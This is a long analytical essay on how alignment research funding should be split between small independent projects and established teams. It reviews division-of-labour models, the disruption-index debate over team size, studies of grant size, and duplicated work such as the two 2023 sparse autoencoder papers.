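In Kitcher's first formula, the first researchers on an approach add the most to its chance of success, which is wrong for agendas that only a larger team can test. Suppose that an approach with fewer than ten people has no chance, and that the formula still holds for ten or more. The split of 15 and 5 now gives only a 0.466 chance of success, because the five people on the second approach achieve nothing. The only split that gives both approaches a chance is ten and ten, at 0.506. The community does best by putting all 20 people on the first approach, at 0.519. If the minimum were eight instead of ten, a split of 12 and 8 would still be slightly better than concentrating, at 0.529.

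Kitcher also considered a smoother version, in which progress is slow at first, speeds up once enough people have joined and slows again as the approach fills up. If the favourite needs the whole community to reach its full chance of success, everyone should join it. If each approach needs less than half of the community, both can have all the people they can use. A minimum team size that rules out a second agenda in a field of 20 people may therefore be no obstacle in a field of 200, but a two-person project would still be too small, however large the field.

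Whether researchers divide themselves sensibly without direction depends partly on what motivates them. Kitcher's chemists all choose the better method if each wants only to use the method most likely to work. Ambition can lead some of them to choose differently. If whoever finds the answer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, some will prefer a less crowded method. When a few people are enough to give each method nearly its full chance of success, the prize produces a division close to the best one.

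In the example with 20 researchers, nobody leaves the first approach for the second, although the field would gain if about five people did. With all 20 on the first approach, each has a 2.6% chance of the prize, while the first person to switch would have 1.9%. A minimum team size makes this worse because one person who switches can achieve nothing alone. Kitcher's remedy was the laboratory director, who can change methods and take the graduate students along. A demanding new agenda may therefore be easier to start in a field with several established teams than in a field of independent individuals.

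### Searching an unknown landscape

The researchers in Kitcher's model already know how valuable each approach is, but in alignment, finding that out is a large part of the work. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) presents a computer model of researchers who have to discover the value of each approach as they go.

They represented a research topic as a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is an approach, a particular combination of question, method and background theory, and its height is the importance of what a researcher would learn from it. Most of the grid is flat and worthless, except for two hills. The simulated researchers start on the flat ground and move one square at a time. "Controls" climb when they can and ignore everyone else. "Followers" prefer neighbouring squares where others have already done well. "Mavericks" also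 want to climb, but prefer squares that nobody has tried.

Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, after 80 rounds on average. Ten controls found both in 95% of runs but took about 6,000 rounds, and ten followers never found both. A group of 400 followers explored 17% of the valuable squares. Adding ten mavericks raised this to 28%, and Weisberg and Muldoon inferred that the mavericks had helped the followers start moving. They concluded that a community should have a few mavericks and many followers, assuming that being a maverick costs more.

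Much of this result, which strongly favours small independent projects, came from programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, inspected the original code. On flat ground, the controls stood still 98% of the time. A follower with nobody nearby stepped back and forth forever, because it counted the square it had just left as a successful approach. The code used "greater than or equal to" where it should have used "greater than".

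With the errors corrected, ten controls found both peaks in every run, typically in 93 steps, while ten mavericks did so in only 75% of runs. Alexander and colleagues also counted each type's discoveries separately. A hundred followers explored 23% of the valuable squares when alone and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The mavericks had not stimulated the followers, so the whole improvement came from the mavericks' own discoveries.

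A community also didn't need a mixture of types to search well. When Alexander and colleagues had 100 researchers all follow the same rule, turning away from anyone who came too close, the group explored 86% of the valuable ground in 200 steps. A funder could aim for a similar spread of approaches by checking whether anyone else is already doing what an applicant proposes, without having to look for unusual people.

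How much researchers gain from copying each other also depends on the shape of the landscape. Two smooth hills make it easy to learn from others, because an approach close to a good one is usually good too. Alexander and colleagues also tried rugged landscapes, where the value of each part of an approach depends irregularly on several other parts. There, copying a change that had worked for someone else made no difference to researchers' final results, whereas on one smoother landscape it cut the average search from 998 steps to 278. Nobody knows which kind of landscape alignment resembles. Other agendas can borrow a method for detecting deception if it is useful whatever else a researcher assumes about AI, but not if it works only alongside one group's assumptions.

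In *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, also published in 2015, Thoma objected to the followers for a different reason. They spent much of their time repeating other people's work, which had no value in the model and which real scientists don't usually do. Thoma replaced them with "extractors", who do work close to the best existing results without repeating it, and replaced the mavericks with "explorers", who move as far as they can from what others have done.

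The best mix of explorers and extractors depended on how far researchers could see and move. When they knew only about adjacent squares, explorers alone were fastest, because extractors could not follow up discoveries they never heard about. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had found 15% of the total value, compared with 8% for a group that was half extractors. When researchers could see and move at least three squares, mixed groups did best. When they could see the whole landscape, progress slowed again, apparently because extractors neglected the lower hill once someone had found the higher one.

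This is the best support the landscape models give for a field with both small projects and established teams. Small groups can do the exploring, but this works only if somebody notices what they find and is free to work on it. A team committed to its founder's plan may neither notice the findings nor be free to pursue them.

Extractors working within ten squares were also more than four times as productive as the explorers in the same group, although the group did better with both. A funder who compared their results would stop paying the explorers. Thoma suggests that prestige and money for novel work may keep real scientists exploring. If Braun's complaint about incentives is right, alignment doesn't offer enough of either.

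### Should groups tell each other less?

A field can start with many agendas and still end up with one if everyone hears the same early results and draws the same conclusion. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) found that a community is sometimes more reliable when its members know less about one another's experiments.

In Zollman's simulation, doctors choose between an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They know the old treatment's rate but not whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor uses whichever seems better, then updates that belief with their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. A doctor who gives up on the new treatment stops producing evidence about it. If everyone hears about the same unlucky results, they may all give up and never discover the mistake.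 When each doctor hears from only a few others, somebody is more likely to keep using the new treatment until better results arrive, but the community takes longer to agree.

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) describes a similar case in research on stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers turned to stomach acid. A few kept pursuing the bacterial hypothesis, and decisive evidence for it appeared in the 1980s.

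But Zollman's effect holds only under narrow conditions. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulation at least 10,000 times for each of many settings, varying the number of doctors, the number of patients each treated per round and the gap between the treatments. Poorly connected communities were more reliable only when there were few doctors, little data per round and a very small gap, and otherwise they were just slower.

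*An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) used a model built on different principles and also found no benefit from isolation. Its simulated researchers looked for objections to rival theories and for replies to objections against their own. Sharing more information with other groups helped or did no harm. Groups that shared nothing were slower and less likely to end up favouring the best theory.

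Parts of alignment may well fall into the narrow range where Zollman's worry applies, because only a few people work on some questions and their experiments seldom show clearly which of two agendas is better. But keeping groups ignorant of each other is a clumsy remedy. Zollman's doctors go wrong because the last doctor testing the new treatment stops. A funder can pay someone to continue with an unpopular agenda while everyone still reads everyone else's results. Rosenstock and colleagues also note that there are other ways to improve a hard inquiry, without the drawbacks of communicating less. In their simulations, collecting more data each round was enough to remove the advantage of isolation.

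### The missing cost of leads

In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, researchers can try an approach without using any resources, and they immediately learn its exact value. Kitcher assumes that the community will recognise a correct answer when it gets one. These assumptions don't hold for alignment, which has very little ground truth for judging approaches or answers.

A more serious limitation for this debate is that any researcher in these models can start a new approach, whereas Kidd thinks that requires a research lead.

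In the example with 20 researchers, suppose the five people on the second approach have no lead, and this halves its chance of working with unlimited effort from 20% to 10%. The split of 15 and 5 then gives a total of 0.505, which is worse than the 0.519 from leaving everyone on the first approach. Suppose instead that the five take a lead from the first approach, and this lowers its chance with unlimited effort from 60% to 50%. The total then falls to 0.467. In this example, the second approach is worth starting only if it has a lead whom the first can spare.

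Kitcher also held the number of researchers fixed, but a field can train more research leads. None of these models includes that training, so they can't show whether small projects or established teams would produce more agendas in the long run.

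## In other sciences, do small teams and small grants produce more?

Models like these show what would happen if researchers behaved in particular ways, but older sciences have records of what researchers actually did, covering millions of papers and grants. The best-known finding from those records favours small groups. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) reported that small teams tend to open new directions while large teams build on existing ones. It analysed 44 million journal articles, 5 million American patents and 16 million projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

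In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans advises funders to act like a venture capitalist instead of a big bank, paying for many small, largely disconnected projects and expecting most to fail. This closely matches the case for small bets. But the finding behind this advice depends on one measure of whether a paper changed its field, and in October 2026 two researchers at Princeton showed that this measure has a serious flaw.

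### How the disruption index works

A citation count shows how much attention a paper received, but not whether it sent other researchers in a new direction. Wu and colleagues therefore used the disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. The index measures whether later papers that cite a paper also cite the earlier work in its reference list. If they don't, the paper has presumably replaced that work.

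Let P be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. Let B be the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. The index is

D = (P − B) / (P + B + R)

and it runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a new paper has a single reference. Six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both, and two cite only the reference. The score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. If all ten had cited only the new paper, it would be 1, and if all ten had cited both, it would be −1.

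Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two physics papers that have similar numbers of citations. Most researchers who cite Bak and colleagues' paper on self-organised criticality don't cite its references, because it started a new line of research. A 1995 paper by Davis and colleagues reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that other physicists had already described in theory. Later authors almost always cite it alongside the earlier work it built on, so it counts as developing an existing idea. It still won Wolfgang Ketterle a Nobel Prize, so a low score doesn't mean that a paper was unimportant. Alignment also needs work that develops existing ideas, since someone has to find out whether a proposal such as debate works in practice.

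An earlier version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), found that disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software as teams grew from one person to 50. A solo author was as likely as a team of five to write a paper in the most cited 5%, but 72% more likely to write one in the most disruptive 5%. Small teams also drew more on old and unpopular work.

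The difference might arise because different kinds of scientist prefer different team sizes. To check this, Wu and colleagues compared papers that the same person had written in smaller and larger teams, and about two thirds of the difference remained. Each additional author lowered the score by about 0.0002, which is tiny in absolute terms because most papers score close to zero.

The evidence for patents and software was less solid. When Wu and colleagues used citations from patent applicants, disruption fell as teams grew, but when they used citations from patent examiners, it rose. They preferred the applicants' citations because examiners tend to list competing inventions instead of the ones an inventor built on. They counted a software project as citing another if one of its main programmers had copied the other's code. Only 26,900 of the 16 million projects were in the network they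 used to calculate disruption.

They also argued that large teams later pick up what small teams start. They followed 2,640 papers that had up to three authors and became famous only after a long delay, and found that a growing share of these papers' citations came from larger teams. But the average paper had two authors in 1954 and 5.5 in 2014, so this share would probably have grown regardless of what the small teams had done.

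### Why long reference lists lower the score

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) attribute most of small teams' advantage on the disruption index for papers to the length of reference lists. A paper's score falls as its reference list gets longer, even if its influence stays the same.

In the example above, suppose the new paper had listed a second reference. Two of the six papers counted as citing only the new paper also cite this second reference, and two other papers cite the second reference alone. Later researchers' citations are the same as before, but P falls from six to four, while B and R both rise from two to four. The score drops from 0.4 to zero.

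Huang and Xie found the same effect in 47 million papers. The average score falls steeply as the number of references rises to about 30, then stays near zero. They also shuffled the citations among papers, which destroyed the information about who had built on whom but kept the number of citations each paper gave and received almost unchanged. About 85% of the decline remained.

Larger teams tend to cite more, though not in every decade. In the 2010s, papers with one author had 36 references on average, and papers with ten or more authors had 43. But in the 1980s, solo papers averaged about 25 references, and papers with ten or more authors averaged only 22. Across the whole dataset, though, solo papers more often have very short reference lists, and short lists get the highest scores.

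To compare team sizes fairly, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from papers with two or more authors until their reference lists were as short as those of solo papers, then recalculated the index. Disruption now rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years after publication, for 30 years or without a limit.

This correction may go too far. A solo author who lists only ten papers has probably chosen the ten most relevant. Randomly deleting 20 of a team's 30 references may remove the closest predecessors, and later papers that cite those predecessors will then be counted as if they hadn't. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which references remain as well as how many, and they don't treat the result as a causal estimate. They also cite an earlier analysis by Petersen and colleagues, who found that the small-team advantage mostly disappeared, but did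 not reverse, when they adjusted for the numbers of references and citations.

### Scoring one reference at a time

Huang and Xie's own measure, the One-Reference Disruption Index or 1D, doesn't delete anything. It scores the paper against each reference separately, as if the paper had cited nothing else, and then averages the scores. In the example with two references, six later papers cite the new paper without the first reference, two cite both, and two cite the first reference without the new paper, which gives a score of 0.4. The second reference has the same counts, so the average is also 0.4, and the longer reference list has not lowered it.

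To test 1D, they used six collections of papers that experts had recognised as important. For each collection, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen recognised paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A useless measure would give 50%.

| Recognised papers | Papers tested | Standard index | 1D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 73% | 98% |
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 79% | 94% |
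| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 99 | 60% | 98% |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 40% | 98% |
| *Science* breakthroughs of the year | 318 | 26% | 95% |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 55% | 94% |

The standard disruption index usually ranks a *Science* breakthrough below an ordinary paper. When measured with 1D, average disruption rises with team size in all four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

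But 1D may partly measure popularity. If a paper has 1,000 citations, one of its references has 100, and 50 later papers cite both, the paper scores (950 − 50)/1,050, or 0.86, against that reference. A paper with only ten citations, none from papers that also cite the reference, scores just 10/110, or 0.09, even though it has completely displaced the reference among the people who use it. Prizewinning papers usually have many citations, so a measure that rises with citations would pass this test whether or not it captured disruption. Larger teams also receive more citations on average. Huang and Xie show that the length of the reference list can't explain 1D's success, but they report no similar check for citation counts.

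Disruption also differs little between small and large teams. Huang and Xie estimate the rise in 1D from solo authors to teams of ten or more at 0.06 in their paper and 0.019 in its supplement. The standard deviation across individual papers is about 0.15, so by either estimate team size is a weak predictor of how disruptive a particular paper will be.

Nobel-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same fields and decades. A few huge collaborations could account for some of this gap, since a single paper with 1,000 authors would add about two to the average of 500 papers. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that large teams seldom produce breakthroughs. But it doesn't show that breakthroughs need large organisations, since six authors could all belong to one professor's group.

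The 2019 claim is therefore no longer good evidence that small teams produce more disruptive papers. The opposite claim has weaker support than the criticism of the original, because it depends on a deletion method that may overcorrect and a measure that may give popular papers higher scores. Huang and Xie examined only scientific papers, so their work doesn't affect the results for patents and software, which already had weaknesses.

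Both studies left out work that nobody had cited, so they provide little evidence about failure. In Huang and Xie's data, 39% of solo papers and 14.5% of papers with ten or more authors had no citations. Some of those solo papers may be editorials and other short pieces, but a funder who backs individuals should probably expect more of the work to go unnoticed.

### What happens when small teams get grants

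Wu and colleagues also looked at about 4.9 million papers from 2008 to 2012, some of which acknowledged grants from large public funders such as America's National Science Foundation and the European Research Council. Small teams with these grants were no more disruptive than large teams, and the disruptive small teams were mostly the ones without them. This should worry anyone who funds small, speculative projects.

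They suggest that cautious reviewers might reject unusual proposals, or that applicants might expect this and propose something safe. A small team might also feel bound by the plan it had promised, even after finding a better question. If so, funding small groups isn't enough to get unusual work. It also matters how the funder chooses them and whether it lets them change course, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute did.

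This result depends on the same faulty index. Funded papers may have longer reference lists than unfunded ones, which would artificially lower their scores. The result isn't reliable enough to use until someone has repeated it with a better measure, and the same is true of Evans's advice to funders.

### One large grant or two small ones

Studies of grant size address the more practical question of what a funder gets for its money. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, describe the relationship as I = aF^b, where I is a researcher's scientific impact, F is the researcher's funding, and a and b are constants estimated from data. If b is 1, doubling a grant doubles the impact. If b is below 1, the impact less than doubles, and if b is above 1, it more than doubles, perhaps because students and technicians in a large group help each other.

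Suppose a funder divides a budget F equally among n equally good researchers. If each has an impact of a(F/n)^b, their total impact is aF^b × n^(1−b). When b is 1, the number of grants makes no difference. Four small grants have twice the total impact of one large grant when b is 0.5, and half when b is 1.5.

Fortin and Currie estimated b for 374 university researchers who won grants from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council in 2002. They added up each researcher's funding over four years and compared it with the papers the researcher published in roughly the same period and the citations those papers had received by 2012.

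| Estimates of b | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Total citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations to the best paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of very highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Eleven of the twelve estimates are below 1, seven of them significantly. The exception, for citations in chemistry, is not significantly above 1. Funding explained only 3% to 28% of the differences in impact among researchers.

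Fortin and Currie then compared one researcher on a double grant with two researchers on average grants. On average, the double-grant researcher's best paper received 14% fewer citations than the pair's best paper, and the pair produced 20% more highly cited papers. The double-grant researcher's best paper could expect 58% more citations than the best paper from either member of the pair alone, but a funder who supports both benefits from whichever does better. Researchers with equal funding differed so much that adding a second person was worth more than giving the first extra money.

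There may also be a minimum useful grant. In animal biology, the number of papers barely changed with funding below about $25,000 a year. Above that level, b was 0.98, so output grew almost in proportion to funding. Chemistry showed a similar pattern above about $16,000. Fortin and Currie had too few researchers to be confident about these thresholds, but if the thresholds are real, splitting a grant in half could sometimes leave two people with too little to work with.

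### Do small grants produce more new topics?

Citations can take years to arrive and may favor fashionable work. Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023) looked for new ideas more directly in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*. They examined 182,810 Japanese grants in life science and medicine that began between 1991 and 2013, and counted how often the grantees' papers carried "emerging keywords", the 5% of subject terms in the PubMed database whose use was growing fastest at the time. They gave extra weight to terms that became at least ten times as common within a decade.

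Researchers with larger grants generally used more emerging keywords, but not in proportion to the money. Grants of less than 5 million yen produced the most per yen. Several of the best schemes were not limited to applicants with outstanding records, and one for early-career scientists ranked third out of 17.

This is the most encouraging result for people who want to fund newcomers, but the method favours small grants. Ohniwa and colleagues credited each grant with everything its lead investigator published in the next six years, including work that other funders had paid for. A grant of 1 million yen that made no difference would still have looked like good value. They also counted other project members' papers only if the lead investigator was an author, which puts large grants at a disadvantage because they pay for more people. A scientist who joined a fashionable topic while it was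 growing scored the same as the person who had started it.

### Grants can also be too small

Most other studies have also found that large grants bring diminishing returns. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers, 19 of which measured the relationship between grant size and results. In 17 of these, larger grants made no difference, made things worse, or brought smaller and smaller gains above a certain size. The other two found that larger grants did better, but neither checked whether the gains shrank as grants got larger. One of the 17, Mongeon (2016), studied 12,720 researchers in Québec and found that the best funded did not stand out for either the quantity or the impact of their work.

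Diminishing returns above a certain size are a reason to avoid enormous grants, but not a reason to make grants tiny. The size at which returns diminish varies greatly. In one American study that Aagaard and colleagues describe, a laboratory's output rose only modestly with funding above about $300,000 and fell above about $750,000. In another, on mental health research, returns diminished only when a single project received more than $4.5 million. The review concludes that grants can be too small as well as too large. It also cites several studies in which groups of about five to eight people were the most productive, a size at or above the upper limit for a small bet in alignment.

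Wahls (2018), in *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*, uses data from the National Institutes of Health to argue for a minimum grant of $200,000 and a maximum of $800,000. An extra dollar produced the most for investigators who already had about $400,000 a year, including overheads. At $200,000 or $800,000, it produced only about 25% to 40% as much. Wahls suggests that investigators with less than $400,000 lack the staff to be productive.

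If this curve is right, the best grant may be larger than $400,000. A grant's average return per dollar rises as long as each extra dollar produces more than the average of the dollars before it. A funder should therefore increase the grant past the point where extra money is most productive, until the next dollar would produce no more than that average. Wahls still argues for spreading money more widely than the institutes did, because a fifth of grantees received more than $800,000. Wahls calculates that capping their funding would have freed enough money to raise the smallest grants to the minimum and pay for about 10,500 more investigators at $400,000 each.

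The best size also differs between subjects. Duan (2022), in *How large of a grant size is appropriate?*, compared projects from one Chinese grant programme with the most productive projects that had similar money and staff. In physics, the most productive teams had about four people, while the average team had seven. In management research, the most productive teams had nine or ten, slightly more than the average. Geography projects would have benefited from somewhat larger grants. Duan left out projects that had published nothing, so the study provides little evidence about the risk of complete failure. Because the grants were all broadly similar in size, it also can't show how very small or very large ones would have done.

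Some research can't start without concentrated funding. Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, mention telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers, which many scientists can then share. They also cite the argument that small groups often have too few people for their discussions to produce new ideas. They describe a mix of grant sizes, weighted towards smaller grants for more researchers, as a moderate position, but they don't recommend a single policy. They say finding the right balance needs systematic study that nobody has yet done. They note that applicants almost always ask for close to the maximum, so a funder that wants some small projects may have to offer a separate, smaller grant alongside the large one.

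These findings are a stronger argument for funding several medium-sized alignment groups than for funding individuals for a few months each. They are also an argument against giving one team all the money, unless the work needs expensive shared resources. Experiments on the most capable models may need them, but much theoretical work doesn't.

### How much of this applies to alignment?

The number of authors on a paper is a poor measure of how independent they were. Three Google DeepMind employees who publish together count as a small team, although they may use the company's computers and work on a question their manager chose. A paper with ten authors may come from ten separate institutions. So even if small teams were more disruptive, that could support small projects inside established organisations rather than new organisations, and we can't tell which from the studies of team size.

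Wu and colleagues' pattern held in about 90% of disciplines. Computer science and engineering were among the few consistent exceptions, perhaps because researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences and the database covered only journals. Much alignment research is computer science, one of the fields where the original finding was least secure.

The grant studies have a different limitation. Their subjects were mostly established investigators who could choose a question and run a project, and many were what this debate calls research leads. The findings may not apply to dividing money between people fresh from a fellowship, who may not be ready to lead a project. The Japanese schemes for less proven researchers come closest to small bets, but even there the applicants belonged to approved institutions, and reviewers rejected most applications.

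Those institutions also paid many of the costs. The Canadian grants covered expenses such as supplies, students and fieldwork, and the Japanese grants did not pay the lead investigator's salary. This can make small grants look more efficient than they are. Suppose a university spends $150,000 a year on a professor's salary and laboratory, and research output is proportional to total spending. Doubling the professor's grant from $30,000 to $60,000 increases total spending from $180,000 to $210,000, so output rises by 17%. Someone who looked only at the grants would estimate b at about 0.22 and conclude that returns fall steeply, even though every dollar produces the same amount of research.

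In this example, two professors with $30,000 each would produce 71% more than one professor with $60,000. But the grantmaker gets this extra output only because a university pays the second professor's salary. A donor who funds an independent alignment project usually has to pay salaries too, and so would lose most or all of the advantage. Grants to academics who already have a post would keep it, and might be one of the cheaper ways to start a new agenda.

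Finally, the studies mostly compare researchers who happened to have different amounts of money, and grant size depends on many other things. Expensive subjects need larger grants, and famous scientists win more money and also attract more citations. Fortin and Currie found that researchers whose grants grew did not then publish more, and that earlier impact was the best predictor of later impact. That suggests the person matters more than the size of the grant. Supporters of many small alignment projects could use this to argue for trying more people, and supporters of established teams could use it to argue for backing people with a track record.

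Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that none of these studies assigned grants at random, so they can't support strong claims about the effects of grant size. Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery to choose among proposals for exploratory research that its reviewers consider good enough. An alignment funder could do the same, then draw lots again to decide which winners receive larger grants. Comparing the two groups a few years later would give better evidence, because chance would have decided who received more.

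## Does scattered work build on itself, or is it repeated and lost?

A study of grants can count published papers, but a field gains little from papers that nobody uses. Critics of small independent projects worry that much of the work these projects produce goes unused, even when it is good. They often treat several different problems as one: other researchers may ignore a result, two groups may unknowingly do the same work, a group may abandon an agenda without saying why, or groups may describe their work in such different words that nobody can tell whether they agree. Large teams avoid some of these problems but also cause some, because companies keep many of their results private.

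### Results that nobody picks up

A small independent group usually has money for one project. When the money runs out, the researchers take other jobs, and unless an outsider wants to continue the work, nobody maintains the code or runs the obvious next experiment. In an established team, a colleague can start on that experiment the following week.

People outside the team may not benefit, though. AI companies have tightened control over what their staff publish since about 2022, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a December 2025 news article in Transformer. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for anything unflattering. Researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to pass this review, so some work that others could have built on was never done.

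Nobody knows how much alignment work other groups check or build on. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external stress test of its central claim. Navaie concludes that such checks can't be common, since the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is only 28% of papers. But this was a small pilot with one person judging the papers, and new papers can rarely pass the test because other groups seldom have a chance to replicate a result before publication.

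### Agendas that stop without an explanation

Better evidence about abandoned work comes from *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, Arb Research's list of who is working on what, and its two earlier editions. The first, in 2023, complained that the field had "nearly no ratchet". Researchers had no common knowledge of what everyone was doing, which agendas people had abandoned and why, or which had merely changed names. One of the compilers, who had entered the field five years earlier, thought the active agendas had changed completely since then.

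Small groups are especially likely to leave no record of their work, because nobody pays them to write one after the grant ends and a frank account of failure may not help their next application. In an established team, the people who tried an idea are often still around to warn a newcomer, but large organisations may not tell outsiders. In the 2025 edition, the entry for OpenAI lists no public alignment agenda and no named successor to Superalignment, the company's former programme for aligning AI systems much smarter than people.

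The 2025 edition covers about 70 agendas and has about 800 links, up from roughly 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The compilers moved inactive agendas to a "Graveyard", usually after asking the people involved whether the list was missing any work. This partly fixes the problem that the first edition described, because someone now records that an agenda has stopped. Finding out why it stopped is harder, since the compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and found technical critiques "somewhat rare".

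The list also contains mistakes. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* dropped an agenda that a researcher was still working on, and the compilers put it back after the researcher noticed. In 2025, a reader reported that the entry on their organisation gave false titles for three of its outputs and cited a nonexistent critique, all apparently made up by a language model. Someone relying on the list could easily conclude that an active agenda had been abandoned, or search for a paper that doesn't exist.

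### When groups don't share a vocabulary

Small groups often form around one person's way of seeing the problem, and new ideas tend to bring new terms. Large teams coin terms too, and theirs spread further. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the history of "mechanistic interpretability", a term Chris Olah coined while at OpenAI to distinguish the study of circuits inside image-recognition models from the usual method of highlighting the pixels that influenced an answer.

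Researchers from this group then moved to Anthropic and began studying language models. Academics who worked on language had been doing similar research since at least 2016. But until mid-2023 the newcomers mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and many of the academics didn't know it existed. The term can now refer to research on the causal mechanisms inside a model, any study of a model's internals, work by one particular community, or interpretability in general.

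When the two communities met, the academics complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods. One example is activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a model's internal activity with its activity on a different input and see how the output changes. A popular 2022 guide credited the technique to a paper from that year, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Most of the complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote are social media posts, which are better evidence that the academics were irritated than that time was wasted.

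Even so, researchers who ignore the older work risk repeating its mistakes. For example, academics trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to learn what information a model's internal activity contained. They then discovered that some probes seemed to extract more from random data than from a trained model.

A wider gap separates AI safety from AI ethics, which studies harms such as bias and unfair treatment. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 conference papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

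Roytburg and Miller classified papers by keywords, so two groups that used different words for the same problem could count as separate fields. For example, safety researchers' "interpretability" and ethics researchers' "transparency" both concern how hard it is to see what a model is doing. Also, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both keyword lists, which suggests more mixing than the main result does. Roytburg and Miller studied who writes together because they considered citations a noisy sign of influence, so their figures can't show whether the two sides read each other's work. There seems to be no comparable study of whether small alignment groups and established teams use each other's results.

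### Does the field's publishing system reward reinvention?

Much alignment research appears on LessWrong, a discussion site, and on the AI Alignment Forum, which launched in 2018 according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. One reader, replying to Soares's claim that alignment researchers don't "stack", or combine their efforts well, put part of the blame on the forums' culture. People there enjoyed formalising their own ideas and earned more approval for it than for reading the literature, the reader said, while academics who ignored earlier work couldn't publish. The reader thought the field could have understood predictive AI systems several years sooner by building on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

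This gives academic reviewers too much credit. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that when mechanistic interpretability researchers started publishing at conferences, the differences only became more visible. Peer review also isn't always very useful to authors. In a discussion of *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, an earlier proposal, a commenter with several physics papers recalled that the only useful feedback from reviewers was about a typo.

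The forums are also faster than academic venues. Transformer quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, as saying that even the fastest conferences took about three months, a long time in AI. Some researchers have another reason to avoid academic venues. When David Krueger, an AI professor, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish there, one common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. That is reasonable for an established team, but it doesn't help a researcher elsewhere who is about to repeat the work.

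The new Alignment Journal is trying to improve on both systems. It plans to pay reviewers about $500 to $2,000 per paper and to have one reviewer write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. It invites refutations, counterexamples and failed attempts at formalisation, and will accept syntheses of existing research. These policies could make it easier to publish failures and spot duplication.

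But a lot of empirical alignment research wouldn't qualify for the journal. In 2026, the Alignment Journal said that it would normally reject, without review, benchmarks and interpretability papers that only report findings about a model. It asks for claims that would still be important if a particular model or dataset disappeared.

### Sparse autoencoders in 2023

A research lead can prevent accidental duplication within a team by knowing what everyone is doing. Duplication between organisations is harder to prevent, particularly when one is a company that hasn't published its work yet. In the best-known recent case in alignment, a small group and Anthropic both applied sparse autoencoders to language models in 2023.

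A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the model hard to interpret. One explanation is that the model represents more features than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each feature. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to find these combinations. It learns a large dictionary of possible features, then reconstructs the model's internal activity at any moment using only a few of them.

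If x is the original activity, x̂ is the reconstruction and c lists how active each feature is, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second, where α sets the balance between the two, penalises the features' total activity, so the network tends to use only a few at a time. If training goes well, a feature responds to something a person can recognise, such as certain uses of an apostrophe.

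*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) came out in September. Its five authors had affiliations including MATS, Apollo Research and the open research group EleutherAI. Anthropic's version, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), came out on 4 October and had 24 authors.

Both papers reported that the method found features that people could interpret more easily than neurons, but their experiments differed. Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied two publicly available models with several layers, and also used the features to locate the cause of one specific behaviour. Anthropic studied a single-layer model and, according to its summary of the work, *Towards monosemanticity*, broke down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

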